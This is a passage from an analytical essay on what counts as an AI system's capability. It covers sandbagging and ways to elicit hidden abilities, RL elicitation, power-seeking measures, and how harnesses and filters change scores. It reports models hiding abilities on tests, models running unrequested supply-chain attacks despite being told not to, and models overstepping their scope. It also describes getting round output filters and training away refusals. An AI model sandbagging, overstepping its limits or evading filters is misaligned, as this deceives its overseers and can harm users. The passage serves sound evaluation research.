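The simplest limit is on the amount of data or computing power. It is easy to measure, but it misclassifies some cases. One training example containing the code is enough to teach a system to open the safe that locks for good, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to restore most of a multiple-choice ability they had hidden.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring information instead. A model that gives the right answer a probability of p has a cost of −log₂ p bits on that answer, so a probability of one in eight costs three bits. Their measure is

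EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of training answers, and L is the average cost of a new answer once training is over. The result is the amount of information from the training answers that the model has absorbed and can use on new questions. If the training answers are random, the expected result is zero, however well the model memorises them.

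Suppose two models start with a loss of three bits per answer and end at half a bit after 50 examples. The first model's loss drops to half a bit after one example, so it absorbs only 2.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over the 50 examples and averages 1.75 bits, so it absorbs 50 × (1.75 − 0.5) = 62.5 bits. An evaluator who compared only the scores before and after training would see no difference between the models. These totals suggest that the first model already had most of what it needed, while the second had to learn it.

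Donoway and colleagues explain how one example can make such a difference. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single solved example can show it which kind of answer the evaluator wants. Teaching a new ability usually takes more examples. If a task depends on 20 separate facts and each example contains one of them at random, it takes about 72 examples on average to see them all. The value of each further example can therefore rise for a while as the examples come closer to covering all the facts. A model may also learn the format of the answers quickly and the subject slowly, which can make elicitation and teaching hard to tell apart, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

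These cases are idealised, and the result also depends on the training method. The safe shows a more basic limitation. If all 100 codes are equally likely, learning the right one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That is nearly as little as the first model absorbed, yet giving a model the code is clearly teaching. The difference lies in what the information is about. A model that learns only what kind of answer an evaluator wants must still supply the answer itself, whereas a model that learns the code has been given the answer.

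### Whether the examples contain the missing knowledge

It therefore seems better to ask whether the model could have got the missing knowledge from the examples. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make a similar point about supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When the answers come from a stronger model, a long search or a person using tools, they may contain methods the model would never have produced on its own. Imitation may then add an ability, although people often assume it can only bring out what a model already has.

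This limit works well for separate facts, because an evaluator can check whether a fact appears in the examples, but it works less well for rules. Fifty solved sums don't contain the answers to most two-digit sums, but they might be enough for a model to learn how to carry. The evaluator then needs to know how well the model could carry before it saw the examples, and one way to find out is to give the same examples to a control model.

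Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the English translations of 200 French words. The model usually replies in French and gets 10% right. She fine-tunes it on 50 other French words with their translations, and its score on the 200 words rises to 70%. She repeats the process with a control model that has the same design but was originally trained on almost no French. The control also starts at 10%, because some words, such as "table" and "nation", are the same in both languages. After fine-tuning, it scores 15%.

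The first model gained 60 percentage points and the control gained five. With 200 words, the control's rise from 20 right answers to 30 could easily be chance, but the difference between the two gains could not. None of the test words was among the 50 examples, so the first model must have had a latent ability to translate at least most of them before the fine-tuning.

Now suppose she gets the same four scores on a cipher she invented yesterday. The first model can't have known the cipher, so it must have learned the rule from the fine-tuning examples, and its larger gain than the control's shows only that it learns faster. So a difference from the control doesn't by itself show that the ability was latent. The evaluator should also check that the two models learn unfamiliar tasks equally quickly. If both learned the cipher equally well but only one improved at French, that model's earlier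 knowledge of French would be the likely reason.

She could also check whether the gains extend to tasks she didn't train the model on. If the 50 examples were all nouns and the model got better at verbs too, the training probably changed how it answered, not its vocabulary. This check can also mislead. Teaching a model to carry in two-digit sums might give it a new ability that improves its three-digit sums too, and a hidden ability may come back on one kind of task but not others.

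### Models with hidden abilities

For most models, nobody knows how much ability remains to be elicited. Researchers can instead train a model to perform below its ability unless its input contains a certain password. Because the password contains no information about the task, good performance with it shows that the model still has the ability. Researchers then test whether an evaluator who doesn't have the password can restore the full performance.

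In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues did this with small models on coding, mathematics, finding mistakes in code and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took far more examples, perhaps because each answer is so short that the model learns little from it and can easily memorise it.

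The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. After training on a weaker model's answers, the locked models did better than the weaker model but worse than they did with the password, however many answers the researchers used. This is a serious limitation if a model can do something that no human can do well, because nobody could write good demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rated answers more likely, still recovered most of the performance when only poor demonstrations were available, as long as they weren't too poor and somebody could recognise good answers.

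Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could also tell which models were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were benign but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to find the two sandbaggers.

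The second team first used transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, and classified only one of the five models correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration from the right test fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers. The team still did badly because the same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging.

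Unlike the control in the French example, these benign models were not selected for lacking the ability. One demonstration contains very little knowledge of a subject, so the models' gains probably came from abilities that ordinary testing had missed. An evaluator may not care why a model's first score was low if she only wants to know how well it can do, but she needs to know why if she wants to accuse its developer of hiding something.

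The two studies got different results on whether gains carry over from one set of tasks to another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations for one group of problems restored performance on others, and even on abilities locked with a different password. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on tests where the models weren't underperforming, and this didn't restore performance on the tests where they were, probably because the training tests involved no underperformance to remove. An evaluator therefore can't assume that training on harmless tasks will bring out an ability in a dangerous area. If a gain doesn't carry over, that is also only weak evidence that the ability is missing.

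### Changing a model's internal activity

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers always leaves some suspicion that the answers taught it something. Editing the model's internal activity instead can reduce this suspicion. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) revisits a negative result about such edits from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). As Le, Tan and Williams-King describe that study, prompting and fine-tuning could elicit hidden abilities but pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction could not, and for code only fine-tuning worked.

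Le and colleagues instead set the activity to a particular value. At a given layer, a list of numbers h describes the model's activity. They find a direction v in which this activity differs between good and deliberately poor performance, and replace h with

h − (h · v)v + t v,

where v has length one and t is the value along v when the model performs well. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy in eleven locked models. (A figure above 100% means that the edited model did slightly better than it did with the password.) It also recovered 94% and 99% in two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% in a third.

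In one model, the value along v was −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it performed well, and accuracy rose sharply at about 31. Setting the value to zero recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy because zero is below that threshold. An evaluator who tried only zero might have concluded that little ability could be recovered.

The edit is good evidence that the ability was already there, because the same edit is used for every question and so can't contain the answers. A direction that Le and colleagues found using school science questions also restored performance on a test of hazardous knowledge. However, the method needs examples of the model both performing well and underperforming. A few good examples are enough, but an evaluator who has never seen the model perform well may not have any.

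Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, instructed four models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then recovered accuracy by disabling attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text). They chose heads whose activity had become less connected to that of related heads. Disabling these recovered more accuracy, on average, than disabling the same number at random, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. This is a clear case of revealing an ability, because disabling a component supplies no knowledge. The ability itself was not in doubt, since the researchers could also have restored it by withdrawing the instruction.

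Le and colleagues' edits failed on models trained with circuit breaking, a kind of training that reroutes a model's internal activity every time it runs. The edited models didn't even write coherently. The failure doesn't show that the ability was gone, since another method might have restored it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform without being trained to. In the models that Le and colleagues studied, a few directions controlled much of the underperformance, and natural cases may not have such a simple mechanism. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that reinforcement learning had taught to underperform when it seemed to be under evaluation, but researchers had still rewarded it for doing so. The experiments show that a model with high ability can score low, and that one good demonstration sometimes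 reveals the ability. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary models.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, with a program or another model grading the solutions. This can greatly raise scores on mathematics and coding tests. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or only solves more often the ones it could already solve occasionally.

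Li and Liu show how large a gain can come from changing frequencies alone. This kind of training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was beforehand. If training found the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of answer a against answer b would satisfy

log(qₐ/q_b) = log(pₐ/p_b) + (Rₐ − R_b)/β,

where p is an answer's probability in the base model, q is its probability after training, R is its reward, the logarithms are natural, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, the trained model would be right 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would be right 99.6% of the time. A test with one try per problem would suggest a new ability, although the base model already found the answer once in 100 tries.

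An answer with zero probability in the base model would stay at zero. But language models give almost every text some probability, which is why they have so many abilities on the permissive view. Li and Liu therefore ask what a model can produce with limited sampling, search and training, and call this its accessible support. Training that makes behaviour within this range more frequent is elicitation, and training that extends the range is creation. If the base model gets a problem right once in a million tries and training samples 10,000 solutions, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them will be right and can be rewarded.

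Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that a base model may do much worse than the trained model when each has one try per problem, but overtake it when both have many. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 problems, a base model might have a 10% chance per try of solving each of 80 problems and never solve the other 20. After training, it might have a 90% chance per try on each of 60 of those 80 problems and never solve the remaining 40.

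| Tries per problem | Problems the base model solves, on average | Problems the trained model solves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 54 |
| 10 | 52 | 60 |
| 14 | 62 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

In this example, training did not enable the model to solve any new problems, and it left the model unable to solve 20 that the base model could. The training was still very useful to anyone who needs an answer on the first try.

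A critic can object that the base model's late successes may be guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has about a 23% chance of getting the right answer within 256 tries. Such a program is like the system that picks random codes for the safe with unlimited tries. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would exclude most lucky guesses. The objection is weaker for tasks such as writing a long proof or program, where a guess has almost no chance of being right.

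Another reply is that reinforcement learning can discover solutions that no human demonstrated, because checking an answer is often easier than writing a good one. Li and Liu accept that this can create capabilities, but they attribute them to the whole process, including any search, tools or checks on partial solutions. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten billion runs. If a checker confirms each correct step and the model can retry the others, the model will need about 100 tries at single steps. A model trained on the resulting solutions might then learn to do the whole task in one run, which the base model would almost never do.

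A higher score after training could mean that training added an ability or that it revealed one. If the trained model regularly solves a problem that the base model never solves, even in many tries, that is evidence that training added an ability. If the base model failed 1,000 independent tries, its chance of success per try would probably be below 0.3%. It might still be able to solve the problem, but it would be less plausible that training only made existing successes more frequent. Li and Liu also recommend comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions that a checker has selected from a model's own output. If both produce the same gains, the selection of good solutions explains them, not anything specific to reinforcement learning.

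### How the views of ability describe the result

On the permissive view, the base model in the table can solve 80 problems and the trained model only 60, so training took away 20 abilities and added none. The definition in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* gives the same result, since a 10% chance of success is well above its threshold. On the success view, if reliable success means at least half of all tries, the base model can solve none of the problems and the trained model can solve 60, so training added 60 abilities.

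When a model's sampling is genuinely random, the conditional analysis gives no definite answer to whether the model would solve a problem if it tried once. On Mandelkern's way of assigning chances, training raised the chance that the model can solve each of 60 problems from 10% to 90%, and lowered it from 10% to zero for each of 20 others. These chances describe the change more fully than a list of what the model could do before and after training.

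Under the strictest logics of strategies, neither model can solve any of the problems, because even the trained model might fail on every try. On the know-how view, success rates alone don't show whether training added an ability. If the model followed a sound method before training but often slipped, it may have known how to solve a problem that it got right only 10% of the time, and training may have removed the slips. If it guessed its right answers, it didn't know how to solve the problem, and training that gave it a sound method taught it how.

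In the evaluators' view, the 60 problems were probably within the base model's latent capability, because its own successes gave training something to reinforce. The 20 that the trained model no longer solves may still be within its latent capability. If it could solve them again after a few demonstrations that didn't contain the missing methods, then reinforcement learning had hidden those abilities without removing them.

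## Outcomes a system can reach without planning for them

Schwarz says that, in the effective sense, he can surely beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, because he only has to move the pieces in a certain way. Unlike the system at the safe, which doesn't know the code, he can see the whole board and knows the rules, but he wouldn't find the winning moves however long he planned. Similarly, an AI system can have a series of actions open to it that would lead to an outcome, but its planning would never find them. Is the outcome within its ability?

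A logician who requires only that a winning strategy exist, whether or not the system knows it, will say that a system can have the ability to bring about an outcome without planning for it. Some researchers who measure an agent's control make a similar assumption, since their measures ignore how the agent plans.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that doesn't depend on any particular goal. They noticed that money helps a person, and a large choice of moves helps a player of the board game Othello, because both give more options. Counting an agent's actions is too crude, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the agent's actions as a signal and its later sensor readings as what a receiver picks up. An agent's empowerment is

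max I(A; S),

where A is a series of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and I is the number of bits of information that the reading gives, on average, about which series the agent chose. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which an agent could choose among the series.

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the system can bring about. If a system has two actions at each of three steps, and each of the eight possible sequences leads to a different final reading, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it couldn't sense any difference the last action made, its empowerment would be log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

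The calculation assumes that the agent is free to choose any series of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction *Empowerment* (2013) points out that an agent seeking empowerment does not act with the probabilities that give the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses these probabilities to score a state, not to predict behaviour. The system in the tree therefore has 3 bits of empowerment regardless of how well it plans or whether it plans at all.

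Klyubin and colleagues count only the effects that a system can sense. They remark that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a certain neuron fire, but you will never know you have this control if you never perceive the result. By their measure, a robot's ability to break a vase does not count if none of its sensors would register the damage. To include that damage, the vase's owner would do better to count the possible states of the room, including those the robot cannot sense.

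The calculation can also use an agent's beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the real effects of the agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. Suppose the system faces the safe that locks for good. It can enter one code or leave the keypad alone, and it senses only whether the door is open. Only the code 37 opens the door, so objective empowerment is one bit. But the system gives every code a 1% chance of opening the door, so its subjective empowerment is only about 0.005 bits. If the safe instead allows 100 entries and stays open once opened, both figures are one bit, because the system knows that entering every code will open the door and entering none will leave it closed.

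Subjective empowerment therefore matches the usual judgements about both safes. It doesn't help with the chess player, who already knows what each move does to the board. He can't search far enough through the moves and replies, and neither kind of empowerment accounts for that.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives every state a number. V*(s, γ) is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from state s onwards, where each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

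POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

with the average taken over goals drawn at random. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into a weighted average of later rewards.

Suppose the system in the tree stays in whichever end state it reaches, and only that state matters in the long run. Each end state has a value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The chance that k such values are all below x is xᵏ, so the highest averages k/(k + 1). The best of the eight end states is therefore worth 8/9 on average, while a system that chooses at random averages 1/2. After the first action, only four end states are still reachable, and the best of them averages 4/5. This average falls to 2/3 after the second action and 1/2 after the third.

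Turner and colleagues use the measure, POWER, to show that in many environments, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. They prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment can miss an agent's control over intermediate states. They compare two worlds in which empowerment is the same. POWER is higher in the one where the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently.

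Neither measure gives a figure for a particular outcome, such as opening the safe, but both count an outcome if some series of actions leads to it. This is useful in practice because taking away a system's keypad removes every outcome that depends on pressing keys, however good the system's planning is or becomes.

Turner and colleagues raise an objection to their own measure. Under some policy, the reader would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say she has the power to win. They illustrate the problem with an agent that can go left or right and has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon find the first, second and fifth end states but has practically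 no chance of finding the third or fourth.

With values drawn uniformly, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that knows of only three end states would average 2/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows about. This version rises as the agent learns, even if its surroundings stay the same.

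### What the system's own search finds

The case for answering no starts from how a simple planning program works. The program marks every state that one action would lead to, then every state that a further action would lead to from there, and continues until it has marked its goal. On this account, saying that an agent could reach a state means that its search has found a chain of actions leading there, which it would follow if it chose to. "Could-ness" is a label that the search puts on a state, so an outcome the search never finds doesn't have it.

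The account separates ability from propensity. A person at the edge of a cliff could jump even if nothing would ever make her choose to, because she knows which movement would take her over. The account also explains how an agent whose choice is already determined can have options. To choose, the agent has to work out what would follow from several actions before settling on one.

In the tree, a planner that looks one step ahead marks only 2 states, neither of them an end state. The table shows how the results change when the planner looks further ahead. The planner searches again after every action, and chooses at random when its search doesn't yet reach any end states.

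| Steps it looks ahead | States marked at the start | End states among them | Average value of the end state it chooses | Chance of reaching a particular end state on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 8/9 | 1 |

After three steps, the one-step planner will certainly be in one of the eight end states, yet at the start it had neither marked any of them nor ruled any out. Suppose another planner has to cover a chessboard with dominoes after someone has removed two opposite corners. These corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement will work. A planner that reasons this way has proved that its goal is out of reach. The one-step planner stopped searching before it got to the end states, so its failure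 to mark one is very weak evidence about whether it will get there.

The labels can also be wrong. A planner with an old map may mark the far side of a river as reachable although the bridge has collapsed. Dotty, who thinks her unlocked door is locked, would not mark the corridor outside as reachable. The account seems right about what an agent believes it could do, but these cases show that ability also depends on whether the belief is correct.

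A critic can also ask what justifies marking the results of the planner's first actions at all. The planner assumes that those actions are available, so the account explains distant possibilities in terms of nearby ones and leaves the nearby ones unexplained. Kittle raised a similar objection to analyses based on trying.

The most serious difficulty for the search account is that many systems bring about outcomes without searching for them. The program that enters every code in order reliably opens the safe if it has unlimited tries, but it marks no states, because nothing in it represents the safe. The search account covers only the outcomes a system can aim at, and an owner who wants to know what might happen to her safe also needs to know which outcomes a system can reach without aiming at them.

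### When the search deepens

Suppose an engineer lets the one-step planner look three steps ahead. The tree is unchanged, with 3 bits of empowerment and an average best value of 8/9, but the planner can now reach any end state on request. It has gained an ability if ability is defined by what the search marks, but if ability is defined by what is reachable, the planner already had it and the search now finds it.

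The better description probably depends on what the engineer changed. If she only gave the same program more time, the time is a background condition, and it is natural to say the program could reach the end state given enough time. If she replaced the search procedure or trained a model further, the original might still never find the route, and Harding and Sharadin would say she made a different model.

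*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier results to agents that are not optimal. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits the best. The agent doesn't have to plan perfectly for the argument to apply, but it must be retargetable, meaning roughly that if it chooses death under some assignment, swapping death's value with a fruit's will make it choose survival. An agent that chooses death whatever the values isn't retargetable.

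Turner and Tadepalli's result also covers an agent that picks a final outcome at random and heads for it. They distinguish this from acting at random, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose the first action leads either to a dead end or to a branch with four end states. A system that acts at random will reach the dead end half the time, but one that picks at random among all five end states will go there only a fifth of the time. The second system needs a way of finding the route to whichever end state it picks.

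Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which players collect items in a series of rooms. They consider reward functions that give points for the items a player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room under any of these. The moves that lead out were available to it, but because it never got out, rewards in other rooms could not affect what it learned. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms finds a sword as well as the key in the first room, and a developer can get it to collect either item by changing which is worth more.

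This suggests a test between the two extremes, where an outcome is within a system's ability if some change to the system's goal would lead it to bring that outcome about. The test resembles the conditional analysis, with aiming in place of trying, and doesn't require the system to have found the route already. By this test, DQN can't reach the second room, even though a human could get there with the same controls.

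A recent evaluation shows how quickly better search can change whether a system can reach an outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network without planting any route to the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Given only the objective, they found a route by forming and testing hypotheses. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

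The test was in some ways easier than a real network, because nobody was defending it and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a route to the goal evidently existed, even though AISI had not designed one. Although GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were good evidence about that model, they were poor evidence that the network would withstand the next one.

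### Side effects, lucky hits and unrequested acts

People call an outcome "unplanned" in three different situations. One is a side effect, which happens when a system carries out a plan and its actions also cause something that wasn't part of the plan. A robot that takes the shortest route across a room may knock over a vase that isn't on its map. If a safe has an alarm that goes off after ten wrong entries, a system that enters every code will set it off, even if it doesn't know the alarm exists.

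Side effects can be perfectly reliable. If the robot breaks every vase in its way, its success rate at breaking such vases is 100%, though it never intends to break one. It resembles Hawley's smoker, who annoys Joe by tapping on her cigarette pack without realising it. The robot can't break a vase on request if it doesn't know what a vase is. But a person who has watched it can put a vase in its path and ask it to fetch a cup. From her point of view, the robot can break the vase, and she supplies the plan it lacks.

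A lucky success is different because nobody can count on a repeat. When the program opens a safe by pressing random keys, its success shows that the outcome was possible. The odds determine how much more it shows, as with Susie's bullseye.

The third kind of case is an act that nobody requested. The user or developer didn't plan the outcome, but the system may have planned it in detail, perhaps as a step towards the task it was working on. If it did, the case isn't an example of ability without planning, since the system's own search found the route. When a model takes twenty steps in a sensible order to get something its user told it to leave alone, the result is probably not luck or a side effect.

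An evaluator can often tell these cases apart by changing the circumstances. If she moves the vase out of the robot's way, the robot will leave it alone. If she blocks the route to something a model was seeking on its own initiative, the model will probably look for another route. A lucky success will seldom recur even if she changes nothing.

### What unrequested acts show about ability

If a system does something, it was possible for the system to do it in those circumstances, whether or not anyone asked it to. How often a system does such unrequested things is a propensity, but it can also be evidence of its ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often three models completed a supply chain attack that nobody had requested when AISI ran them in simulations with safeguards off. GPT-5.5 never did so, GPT-5.6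 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%. A supply chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people use.

The rate of completed acts is the share of runs in which the model makes an attempt, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. A rate of 29.2% could mean that a model attempts the act in 40% of runs and succeeds in 73% of its attempts, or that it always tries and succeeds 29.2% of the time. Neither share can be lower than 29.2%, so, apart from sampling error, the rate sets a minimum but no maximum for how often the model succeeds when it tries in those conditions. The older model may have succeeded less often when it tried, or it may have been just as able but less inclined to try.

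A rate of zero in testing doesn't show whether a model can do something. The model may be unable to do it, it may be able but not inclined to, or it may not have met a situation in which the act seemed useful. A zero is also an imprecise measure of propensity, because a model that does something in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never doing it in 100 runs.

Propensities also change with the circumstances. OpenAI tested whether models overstep their permitted scope when a task is hard or impossible. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, the reverse of AISI's ranking. The two tests counted different things in different settings, so both results may be right. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's zero might conclude that GPT-6 Astra couldn't do what it did in AISI's simulations. AISI warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation,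 so its figures may not hold elsewhere either.

To find out whether a model can do something it has never done unprompted, an evaluator has to give it a task that calls for it, in a setting where success would do no harm. If the model still fails after serious attempts to elicit the behavior, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability.

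## Where the system ends: software, filters, users and other agents

AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before counting the model's supply chain attacks, but OpenAI's customers use the model with safeguards on. "GPT-6 Astra can carry out a supply chain attack" may therefore be true of what AISI tested but false of what OpenAI sells. The sentence isn't definitely true or false until the speaker settles what "GPT-6 Astra" refers to, which could be the model's parameters (often called its weights), the weights running inside some software, or the finished product.

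A model's weights only determine scores for the next token, so producing even a single word requires other software. Developers often add a harness, software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. A commercial product may also have hidden instructions and filters.

Harding and Sharadin propose counting a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every test of the model. They treat whatever evaluators vary as a background condition. They put the boundary around the weights because evaluators vary nearly everything else, sometimes even the way the software splits text. When a harness links many calls to a model in complicated ways, they think it is appropriate to treat the whole system as a new model.

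| Subject of the claim | What it includes | What an evaluator may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Parameters and architecture | Prompts, sampling, memory, tools and filters |
| Weights with a harness | Also the memory, tools and repeated calls | Prompts, sampling and filters |
| Product as sold | Also the filters, hidden instructions and fixed settings | What the user types |

Suppose a safe has 100 possible codes and allows unlimited tries. A model that picks codes at random and forgets each one may not open it within 100 tries. If a harness shows the model a list of the codes it has already entered, the model can avoid repeats and is certain to open the safe within 100 tries. "It can open the safe within 100 tries" is then true of the model with this harness. It is also true of the weights if one suitable set of background conditions is enough, as Harding and Sharadin hold. It is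 false of a product that leaves out the list, at least for anyone who needs certainty.

The rule makes the boundary depend on evaluators' habits. If every evaluator used a model through the same filtered service, the filter would count as part of the model, even though someone who stole the weights would not get the filter. Harding and Sharadin judge this kind of convention by its usefulness. The rule helps evaluators talk consistently, but anyone making a decision still has to work out which boundary is relevant to it.

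### Two scores for one model

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much the system's boundary can matter. It consists of simple visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that it measures how efficiently the player does this. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower a model's score, however long it takes.

*VISTA* (2026) sets out the official scoring rule. A finished level scores (h/a)², capped at 1.15, where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number among first-time human players who finished that level. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes the first five at the human pace scores 15/21, or 71%. A model that finishes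 all six but takes twice as many actions as the humans scores only 25%, so the overall score is not the percentage of games solved.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Both scores are from the semi-private set, which has 55 games according to *Schema* (2026). The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

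| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures are the best results with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. With both at high effort, the gap is wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

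An earlier experiment suggests why memory matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest that memory matters.

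The 99.9% describes Astra's weights together with OpenAI's memory features. It is also good evidence about the weights, because keeping a model's own reasoning adds no outside knowledge of the games. Other harnesses do add it. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill in the known game evidently came from the builders. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason.

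The 62.7% measures how well the same weights do when the model has to decide what to write down for later. This ability is narrower, but ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should have it. The Standard figure is also the right one for comparing models. Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase.

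Neither harness quite reproduces the conditions of the human players. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. In that respect the Provider Adapter is probably the fairer comparison, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would surely do worse too.

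### Filters and refusals

A perfect filter would block a model's output whenever it amounted to some harmful act X. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model behind such a filter keeps its general ability to do X but lacks the specific ability to do X in that deployment. The filter masks the general ability, as bubble wrap masks a vase's fragility. The product includes the filter, so it can't do X for its users.

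Real filters are easier to get around. Suppose a model knows that the safe's code is 37, and a filter deletes "37" from everything it writes. A user can ask for the code plus one, read "38", and open the safe. If a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, and the misses are independent, a user who asks 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting one. Whether the product can do X then depends on how many tries its users have.

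A refusal is also a mask, but it comes from the weights. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets the tendency to refuse but not the filter, and may be able to remove that tendency with further training. Harding and Sharadin point out that if very little training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the original model had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the computing power required.

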